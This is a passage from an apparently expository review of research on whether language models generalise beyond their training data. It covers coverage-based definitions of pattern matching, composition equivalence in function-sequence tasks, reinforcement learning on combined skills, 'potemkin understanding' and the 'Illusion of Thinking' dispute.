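Chang and colleagues treat these separate clusters as a failure to represent the true intermediate value, but no learner could recover that value from the answers. If we renamed the intermediate values differently for each second symbol and rearranged the second table to match, every answer would stay the same, so the data can't show whether (1, 2) and (3, 4) share an intermediate value. The slow learning is better evidence of a weakness in the model, because the model eventually scored 96%, which shows that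 most of the answers could be worked out.

### What step-by-step training repairs

One remedy is to train the model to write the intermediate value before the final answer. On a three-step task, this reduced the measured exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, and the data needed then grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps. This makes sense because the model can learn each step as a separate table instead of inferring a hidden value from shared contexts. But each table has *n*² entries, so the number of examples needed to see them all must eventually grow at least as fast as *n*². The measured exponent is probably below 2 because the experiments covered a limited range of sizes.

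Writing out the intermediate value also improved accuracy on the task with path ambiguity, but not to the near-perfect level the model reached on the ordinary task. The model's internal states still depended partly on the second symbol. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the model has to use that symbol again to get the final answer.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, explain more generally why a model needs less training data when it writes out its steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and can be in any of ten states before and after each one. There are 10¹¹ possible routes through it but only 1,000 different single steps. If the model writes down enough at each point to determine what can come next, it can learn the single steps and combine them into routes it has never seen. Nadgir and colleagues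 trained small models on artificial problems of this kind. In one case, the models trained on about one in 10¹¹ of the possible routes and could then reproduce more than 95% of all possible routes.

They define pattern matching differently from Chang and colleagues. For them, the less of the preceding text a model needs to choose the next word, the closer it is to step-by-step reasoning rather than pattern recognition. A model that writes out its steps would count as reasoning on their account, even if it learned each step as a table of memorised entries. They also found that when they inserted a random operation into a model's solution of an equation, models trained to restate the equation after every operation were more easily disrupted and tended to carry errors forward.

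### Two routes beyond coverage

Chang and colleagues name two other ways a model could generalise, both of which can take it outside coverage. They don't consider the list complete.

One way to generalize without pattern matching is to use a property of an operation that holds for every input. If a model has learned that the order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter, it can get 8 + 190 from 190 + 8, even if it has never seen anything that starts with 8. It couldn't get that answer by swapping interchangeable fragments.

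Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found small models that use such properties. They trained the models on lists of products such as "*ab* = *c*", where the letters stood for the elements of a group, a mathematical structure whose multiplication obeys a few fixed rules. The letters changed meaning from one list to the next, so the models couldn't memorise the products. When a list contained *ba* but not *ab*, and the two were equal, the main model gave the right answer for *ab* at least 98% of the time. It was also almost perfectly accurate on eight-element groups that weren't in its training data. Its accuracy collapsed on magmas, structures whose multiplication needn't obey any rules.

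But in some groups, *ab* and *ba* are different. Todd and colleagues traced most of the copying to one component of the model. They found that it promoted the answer it attended to more than 97% of the time, even when that answer was wrong, so this component did not itself check whether the order mattered.

The other route is to reuse an operation in a new position, which Chang and colleagues call shared-operator generalisation. In their task, the two steps used different tables, so knowing one did not help with the other. In ordinary language, a model can use the same fact at either step. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A model first has to recall that John Lennon performed it, and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono.

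Kohli and colleagues trained models on 40,000 artificial facts but showed 5% of them only individually, never in two-step training questions. An ordinary model never learned to combine these facts, however long it trained, but a model that ran its layers several times did. They think an ordinary model may store a fact in its early layers, where the later layers that handle the second step can't use it.

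*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. An ordinary model could answer two-step questions when only the first fact was new to such questions, but failed when the second fact was new to them. It did substantially better when its upper and lower halves shared parameters. However, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary models could compare unfamiliar facts even though they failed to combine them in this way.

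### What the definition can tell us about understanding

Chang and colleagues' definition is useful mainly because it lets researchers list, before testing, which questions pattern matching could solve. In the dispute over GSM-Symbolic, by contrast, researchers had to argue after testing whether lower scores came from pattern matching, arithmetic or chance.

The definition is less useful for deciding whether a model understands. In the random-table task, 2% accuracy outside coverage doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. If a question depends on a random entry that the training data never used, all 50 answers are equally likely, so nobody could do better. The failure Kohli and colleagues found is more informative because the training data contained both facts, and a person who knew them could combine them.

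High accuracy inside coverage doesn't show a lack of understanding either. A model that knew the rules of a task would also get those questions right. In the random-table task, a successful pattern matcher has worked out which pairs share a hidden value and how that value affects the answer, which is all there is to understand about the task apart from the names of the hidden values.

We also can't calculate coverage for a commercial model whose training data are secret. Even with the data, the substitution graph would be too large to build in full, because it needs a point for every possible input of a fixed length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of length 20. Natural text also rarely repeats a long context exactly with only one fragment changed, so few swaps would probably qualify under a strict version of the definition. A looser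 version would need a rule for when two contexts are similar enough, which would bring back the vague idea of resemblance that the definition was meant to replace.

Using general properties seems closer to what most people mean by understanding than the other route beyond coverage, reusing a fact in a new position. Someone who knows that order doesn't matter in addition knows something about every sum, including those they have never seen. Reusing a fact in a new position is also part of understanding it, but in the experiments this depended heavily on whether the model's layers shared parameters. A model could reuse facts this way and still know only a list of separate facts.

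But generalising beyond coverage doesn't by itself show understanding, because a bad shortcut can also apply to every input. The word-overlap shortcut that HANS exposed gives an answer for any pair of sentences, even unfamiliar ones. A test of understanding therefore has to include cases where the supposed property fails. For example, an experimenter could train a model on sums and differences with the larger number always first, then test it with the smaller number first. A model that understands when order matters should give 198 for 8 + 190 and −182 for 8 − 190. One that has learned to ignore order would get the sum right but answer 182 for the difference.

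## Training models on known skills and testing unseen combinations

An experimenter who chooses a model's training data can teach it several skills, hold back some combinations of them, and then test it on those combinations. This removes the guesswork in tests like Skill-Mix, whose designers had to estimate which combinations a model had already seen. The results still conflict, partly because a combination can look new without requiring the model to do anything new. In some studies, models almost never combined skills in ways they hadn't practised, while in others a modest amount of training taught them to.

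### Different sequences with the same result

Pruthi and colleagues studied this problem using small models that learned to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. Among these functions, sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, and mode returns the most common letter, or the alphabetically first if several are tied. Suppose a model has practised sort followed by mode, and the test asks for mode followed by sort. Sorting never changes which letter is most common, and a single letter needs no sorting, so both sequences give the same answer for every string. The model can therefore pass by applying the sequence it has already practised.

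This is composition equivalence, which concerns whole sequences of operations rather than fragments of an input. Two sequences can also be equivalent for only some inputs. Applying filter, then mode, then sort turns "banana" into "a", and so does applying mode, then sort, then filter. But the first sequence turns "kitten" into "e", while the second leaves nothing because the most common letter is a consonant, which the filter removes.

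Pruthi and colleagues measured how new a test was by calculating the share of test sequences that were equivalent to at least one training sequence. To find equivalents, they ran the sequences on 1,000 random strings, linked any two that gave the same output for at least 1% of the strings, and treated all sequences in a linked group as equivalent. They then swapped sequences between the training and test sets to vary the share. The table shows the accuracy of models trained only on final answers, for sequences of six functions.

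| Test sequences with a trained equivalent | Accuracy on test sequences |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

When half the sequences had a trained equivalent, accuracy was 10%. It would have been about 39% if the models simply solved 78% of the sequences that had one, so one equivalent is evidently not enough. In a related test, models had to practise at least four or five versions of a function before they could handle the others.

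The near-zero score at the top of the table depends on the loose 1% threshold. When Pruthi and colleagues counted sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on 95% of strings, models with no shared equivalents still scored 84%. The researchers attribute this to weaker overlaps that the stricter threshold missed. That is plausible, since a model can score well by copying the answer of a sequence that agrees with the new one 90% of the time. On that explanation, the models failed on sequences that resembled almost nothing they had practised, which is a narrower finding than failing on every new function. The groups also tended to end in different functions, so holding out a whole group may have removed familiar endings.

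An experiment with six random ciphers avoids these problems. Each cipher replaces every letter of the alphabet with a different one, and no two sequences of ciphers are equivalent. Applying two different ciphers in order gives 30 possible sequences. Models trained on the final answers for 24 of those sequences did well when given new strings for them, but scored 0% on the other six.

The training data usually contained enough information to work out those answers. Suppose a model is trained on A then B, C then B, and C then D, and tested on A then D. The model could encode the string with "A then B", decode the result with "C then B", and encode that with "C then D". The Bs and Cs cancel, leaving A then D. The models seem instead to have learned each pair in the training data as a separate cipher.

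Adding a function that does nothing raised the scores from zero to nearly perfect. With six ciphers and one do-nothing step, there are 5,040 orders but only 720 different functions, because moving the do-nothing step has no effect. If 80% of the orders are randomly assigned to the training set, a test order has only a 0.2⁶ chance, or about 1 in 16,000, of having none of its six equivalents there. Nearly every "unseen" sequence therefore computed a function that the model had already practised.

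### Where each function appears in training

Models that wrote out the result of every function did much better. They were nearly perfect on new cipher sequences of the length they had practised, as we would expect if they had learned each cipher as a separate step. But their success depended on module coverage, which is how well the training data cover the positions and neighbours each function (or module) has in the test.

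Pruthi and colleagues measure a shift in coverage by comparing how often each function appears in each position. For one position, the shift is

Σ *P*_test(*f*) ln(*P*_test(*f*)/*P*_train(*f*)),

where the sum runs over the functions *f*, and the overall figure is the average over positions. If sort comes first in 90% of training sequences and filter in 10%, and the test reverses these proportions, the shift is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.8. It would be zero if the proportions matched. A similar measure covers pairs of neighbouring functions.

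Accuracy fell steadily as the shift in positions grew, whether or not the models wrote out their steps. Skewing the positions also left fewer distinct sequences to learn from, with 50 instead of 360 in the most extreme case. Having fewer sequences explained part of the drop for the string functions but almost none of it for the ciphers.

These failures count clearly against the models, because someone who can pick out the vowels in a string can do so first or last. Some of the weakness probably comes from how the models represent position, since models that numbered positions from the start of the text were generally more sensitive to the shift than models that tracked the distance between items.

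Writing out steps also didn't guarantee that a model used them. On the string functions, models often reached the right final answer after getting an intermediate result wrong. This never happened with the ciphers, where there is no other way to reach the answer. A benchmark that scores only final answers would therefore overstate how often these models followed the procedure.

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether equivalence matters outside such artificial tasks by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They chose nine functions, each with six implementations. When the training data included four implementations of a function, the model became much better at predicting the output of the others, but it improved only slightly when the data included none. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference,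 so the model wasn't just recognising names. But programs that solve the same problem often have other similarities, such as their loops and data structures, which may have helped the model. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### OMEGA's three kinds of new problem

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, applied the same approach to harder mathematics. They wrote 40 templates that generate problems in six areas, including algebra, geometry and logic puzzles, and tested three kinds of generalisation:

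- **Harder instances:** a model that has practised counting rectangles in an octagon has to count them in a dodecagon.
- **Combined skills:** a model that has practised finding common factors of integers and roots of polynomials has to find a common factor of two polynomials.
- **A new strategy:** a model that has practised counting words case by case meets a problem where another method is far quicker. For instance, how many words of length *n* can be made from *n* − 1 copies each of *a*, *b* and *c*? It is easiest to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that repeat one letter throughout.

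Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. Accuracy sometimes rose substantially even on problems harder than those in training. In logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points on problems as hard as those in training and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. On common factors of integers, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy at the third level from 6% to 10%. At the fifth level, accuracy stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

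The model mostly failed to combine the skills it was trained on. Training raised accuracy on one skill, counting shapes in rotated polygons, from 13% to over 80%, but accuracy on problems that combined two skills typically rose by about 6 points or less. It did not rise at all on problems that combined common factors with polynomial roots. Problems that needed a new strategy were harder still, with accuracy near zero in most cases. On one set of matrix problems, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind but lowered it from 70% to 40% on the kind that needed a new strategy. Training may have made the model more likely to use the familiar method.

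Sun and colleagues' combined problems often require more than using one skill after another, which they intended. In their polynomial example, the two polynomials are

*x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 = (*x*³ − 1)(*x*² + 1) and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4 = (*x*² − 4)(*x*² + 1),

so the common factor is *x*² + 1. The training problem asked for real roots, but *x*² + 1 has none. A model could know how to find real roots and common factors of integers and still not know how to solve this. Its failure is weak evidence that it can't combine skills, because it may have lacked one that the problem needed.

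Sun and colleagues checked the few successes with a control much like a distractor skill. For the two combinations that had improved most, by 7.5 and 15 points, they replaced one or both of the practised skills with a neighbouring one. The gains shrank substantially when they replaced one skill, and often vanished or reversed when they replaced both. The gains therefore depended on those particular skills, not just on extra practice in mathematics.

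The study also tested leading models of early 2025 without extra training. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini scored near 100% on the easiest problems, but their scores fell towards zero on the hardest. These scores don't show the limits of current models, given the research problems that OpenAI's model solved in 2026. Even at the time, a low score didn't always mean that a model lacked the skill. On harder matrix problems, DeepSeek-R1 devoted less of its reasoning to calculation and more to guessing, although its calculations were usually correct.

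### The "Mirage" study

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew a more general conclusion from a much simpler task in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out steps before an answer). They trained models from scratch on two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

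The models were 100% accurate on pairs of operations they had practised. When trained on every pair except rotating twice and then tested on that pair, they always got the intermediate step right but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. In another test, models practised the two operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. They always got the final answer right but never the intermediate step. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so the models could reach the correct answer by writing out the steps in the order they had practised. Zhao and colleagues inferred that written reasoning imitates patterns in the training data and fails outside them.

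The models passed only the tests in which the new pair of operations was equivalent to a pair they had practised. In the first test, the three practised pairs amount to only two functions, because moving letters 13 places along the alphabet twice restores the original string. One function leaves the string unchanged, and the other combines the 13-place move with one rotation. The new pair, rotating twice, is equivalent to neither. In the test with reversed orders, the new pair is the same function as the practised one.

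But equivalence doesn't explain why writing out steps helped so little here, when it made Pruthi and colleagues' models nearly perfect on new cipher sequences. The difference may come from the variety of the training data. A model trained on only three pairs can learn a fixed routine for each, and nothing in its training rewards a more general rule. Pruthi and colleagues' models were trained on at least 24 sequences. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding examples of the missing pair, about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, quickly repaired the failure, which suggests that the models were capable of the task but needed a few examples of it.

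Critics objected that experiments on such small models reveal little about large ones. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that the paper used a model with about 600,000 parameters. The revised version adds models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and reports similar trends in all of them. These results weaken the objection about size, but not a related one about training data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on only two letter operations could not have learned from the many kinds of reasoning in ordinary text. The fine-tuned models had that chance, but narrow fine-tuning may have taught them to treat these strings as a special case.

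Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem that gives their argument little support. It says that the expected test error is at most the training error plus 2*B*Δ and a small term for sampling, where *B* is the largest possible error and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures the difference between the training and test data. When the test contains only new combinations, the two sets don't overlap, so Δ is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the error is no more than about twice the largest possible error, which is true of any model, including one that reasons perfectly.

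### Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much better results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers wrote 25 string functions and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from the name what a function did. In the first stage, the model learned each function separately. It generated worked solutions while it could see the function's code, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the code removed.

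In the second stage, the model trained on problems that apply one function to the result of another, such as func_2(func_16(*x*)). It received a reward for a right answer but no worked solutions. The researchers divided the functions into two sets, used one for this training, and built the test problems from the other. The model had therefore learned each function in the test but hadn't trained on combining any of them.

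They compared this with two other kinds of second-stage training. One used reinforcement learning on single functions. The other used the same pairs but fine-tuned the model repeatedly on its own correct solutions.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
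| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning that included pairs of functions raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to about 15%. Some functions make the string much longer, including one that puts brackets around every character and multiplies the length by five each time. Accuracy could therefore drop as more functions are combined even if the model can still combine them. After this training, the model's most common mistake on three functions was to carry out one of them incorrectly. Before it, and after either alternative, more than half of the mistakes came from ignoring the combination altogether, for example by applying only one function.

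On problems with five functions, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the original model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. This is evidence against the view, which some researchers argue for, that reinforcement learning only makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. If that were so, many attempts should close the gap. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model whose entire pretraining data the researchers knew. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the original rarely solved even with many more attempts.

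Yuan and colleagues also tested transfer to Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an expression with a given value, such as 99 from the numbers 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. The same string training did not help a model that hadn't learned the Countdown basics. The model that improved may have learned something general about using one result in the next step. It may also have learned to work for longer before answering, which helps when a puzzle requires trying many expressions. Comparing answers of equal length would help distinguish these explanations.

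The original Llama may already have had some ability to combine functions, which the first stage of training may have suppressed. That stage used about 116,000 examples with one function each, which could have taught the model to expect only one. Reinforcement learning on pairs would then have partly undone that habit. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with their code in view, would show whether it could already combine them.

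### Training content, model size and the meaning of "unseen"

The biggest reason for the disagreement is whether the training included any combinations of skills. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning failed in OMEGA because the model was trained on each skill separately and was not rewarded for combining them. Their own model failed in the same way when it was trained only on single functions.

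He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with operations on lists and other data structures. A single-step task might insert 4 into [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, to give [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single steps helped little with combined tasks, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on combined tasks improved performance on both kinds. The pattern held in three models with four to eight billion parameters. Part of the difference comes from length, because errors accumulate over a long task.

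The training method also matters, but which method works better varies between experiments. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning succeeded and fine-tuning on correct solutions failed, possibly because correct solutions don't show the model which habits lead to wrong answers. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%, while supervised training on combinations reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to about 50%.

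Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, likewise found that reinforcement learning could extend an ability to combine skills but not create it. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, then rewarded it for solving chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, and not at all otherwise. They describe this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

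The results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Yuan and colleagues' model made 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or 93%. If each has a 0.1% chance, this falls to 1.6%, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, while the other two studies started with longer chains.

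Model size is a less convincing explanation. Qwen2.5-7B failed to combine skills in OMEGA, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is nearly the same size, succeeded with string functions. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models with 4 to 30 billion parameters were trained on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. At every size, they did better on chains of three problems than models trained on separate problems. The smallest scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. None of these experiments used the largest models, so they can't show whether the largest models also need practice at combining skills.

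The studies also mean different things by "unseen". Pruthi and colleagues held out new orders of functions that their models had practised in other sequences. Yuan and colleagues held out functions that their model had never combined with anything, and OMEGA's unseen problems often required an additional idea. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated new structure from length by examining the shape of Countdown solutions. The expressions (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) and *a* − (*b* ÷ (*c* + *d*)) use the same number of operations but nest them differently. What models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to shapes absent from training, though they remained weaker on shapes with most of the nesting on the right.

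Composition equivalence could have inflated Yuan and colleagues' scores as well. Their list has two functions that repeat a string and two that rotate it, and each pair differs only in how the code is written. Another function reverses the order of words, which does nothing to a string without spaces. So some test problems may match ones the model practised. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because the model fine-tuned on correct solutions practised the same kind of compositions and still failed. But the functions are short programs, so anyone with the training and test problems could run the compositions on random strings, find the equivalents and score the rest separately.

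## What a pass or a failure says about a machine compared with a person

Teachers use a twenty-question maths exam to judge whether a pupil could answer thousands of other questions. This works because pupils who solve the twenty without help can usually solve similar ones, but it would not work for a pupil who had seen the exam beforehand. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, therefore depends on who takes the test as well as on the questions.

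Many of the exams that language models take were written for people. Ananya quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning that a model can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without beating them at that ability. The opposite mistake is to treat every failure as proof of a missing ability, when a model can also fail because of how the experimenter ran the test.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

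Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why short exams work for people but may not work for models. One of their examples is the haiku, a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Nobody can check how a student would judge every possible poem, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and each shows up quickly. A student who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will repeat the mistake in poem after poem.

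To make this precise, let *X* contain every string relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and poems. An interpretation *f* assigns 1 to each string that it counts as valid and 0 to the others, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* that only the correct human interpretation can get through:

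if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A model's interpretation of a concept may lie outside *F*ₕ, the set of ways people might interpret it, so the model could agree with the correct interpretation, *f*\*, on every test question in *S* and still differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, elaborate fronts with nothing behind them. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said it didn't rhyme.

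"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Its argument doesn't show that this condition is necessary. Probably no person thinks haikus have nine lines, but if a model treated them that way, asking it for a definition would still expose the mistake. An exam fails only if a model could pass it despite a misunderstanding that models might really have, and we have to test models to find out whether that happens.

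The framework also doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstandings. Someone who knows the 5-7-5 pattern may miscount the syllables in a long word and reject a valid haiku. Under the definition, that single error makes *f* different from *f*\*, so it counts as a misunderstanding of haikus, although we would normally call it a counting mistake when a person makes it.

### Defining a concept and then using it

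Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The keystone was a correct definition, which the models gave 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The table shows the average results for concepts that a model had defined correctly.

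| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues scaled the classification rate so that guessing would score 1, which makes it twice the share of wrong answers. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got 72.5% of the examples right, not that they got most of them wrong. That is still poor for a yes-or-no question about a concept the model has just defined.

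Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept or no consistent idea at all. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it its own answer in a separate conversation and asked whether the answer fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 2% and o3-mini 1.5%. The paper again reports double these figures. DeepSeek-R1 still got 52% of the edits wrong, so this kind of inconsistency probably wasn't the main reason for its mistakes.

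In an automated version of the test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered them and graded their own answers. They also wrote slightly wrong answers on purpose and graded those. The paper gives 0.62 as a lower bound on the potemkin rate, but this figure is also doubled, and the models' grades were unexpected only 31% of the time. o3-mini's rate was 0.66, even though it had almost never contradicted itself about its own examples. The automated test may partly measure something else, such as how well a model can write a slightly wrong answer.

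A larger problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't compare the models with people. Their central claim is that no person would give this combination of right and wrong answers, but they checked it only informally, by listing mistakes they thought someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. Students do sometimes recite a definition that they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge this for the quadratic formula and respond by adding classification questions to the keystone. Even then, few models answered all ten further questions correctly. But even someone who is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

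People might also disagree with some of the official answers. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided which biases each post showed. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine other benchmarks, mostly about social situations, morality and humour. The participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. If people agreed with the experts about as often on the Reddit posts, a model that got 27.5% of them wrong would do about as well as a person.

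### The same design with newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this design to newer models and to rules that a computer can check. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues added five tasks for each puzzle:

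- write a program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five pairs of grids follow it;
- make a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

On 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models solved between 63% and 89% in the usual way, but passed all five new tasks on 21% to 58%. Part of that drop comes from having to pass five tasks instead of one. The rates for passing all five were 7 to 19 percentage points higher than the models' scores on the separate tasks would predict if successes were independent, because the models tended to pass every task on the easy puzzles.

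Beger and colleagues call some of the failures "Potemkin-like". When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its wrong answer matched its program only 21% of the time. But low agreement is almost guaranteed, since a wrong answer will usually differ from what a correct program gives. A person who stated the rule correctly and then coloured the wrong square would show the same mismatch.

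Repeated runs suggest that many of the failures were slips. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of those puzzles were the same. Using 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five tasks, Beger and colleagues compared five different tasks with five attempts at the same task. The model failed at least once 25.5% of the time with the different tasks and 20.2% with the repeated task. Without the task of making a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So for these puzzles, most of the failures would have appeared even if the task had stayed the same.

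The models did much worse on 50 new puzzles, passing all five tasks on 1% to 8% of them. Team members had checked that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle in the usual way. But no group of people attempted the five tasks, so we don't know how far below people the models were.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may know the subject and still fail. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines to separate superficial failures from those that reflect a real difference in capacity.

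Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that researchers usually apply the distinction to models in only one direction, readily doubting a model's success but treating its failures as proof that it lacks the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* names two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human traits into a model too readily, and anthropodenial is dismissing a capacity because it doesn't look human.

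Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways a capable model can fail a test. One is that the test may demand an extra skill. For example, Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether models can tell that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better, and they measured which sentence the models gave a higher probability. The models often did better on the second measure, probably because it doesn't require them to judge grammar.

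A model may also fail a test because it is given too little computation. Researchers gave one experimental model a sentence about glow sticks that didn't fit into jars and tested whether it would pick the glow sticks or the jars as "too big". It favoured the jars after a few rounds of internal processing and the glow sticks after more rounds. Its parameters were the same each time, so the wrong answer didn't show that the model was unable to work out the right one.

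Millière and Rathkopf also rightly object to dismissing a method just because people don't use it. If a model has a way of adding that works for any numbers, it can add, even if its method is nothing like ours.

This approach could let someone excuse any failure by inventing an obstacle, so a proposed obstacle needs to come with a testable prediction. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to say what MNO becomes (MNQ). Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the resulting drop in the models' scores as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which models do badly without tools. If they are right, a model that gets help with counting but not with the analogy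 should regain most of the points it lost.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that reason at length before answering. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

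The models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of space left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

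Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, so models were marked wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long answers short. In a replication on Twitter, one model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, though in a small number of trials.

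The objection about impossible puzzles is clearly correct, but the one about length is only partly convincing. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (words or word fragments) per move, the 64,000-token limit has room for all the moves of a 12-disk puzzle, yet the models failed before reaching nine disks. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models cut their answers short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that, with eight disks, the first illegal move came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move. Writing the program doesn't show that a model worked out the solution either, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online.

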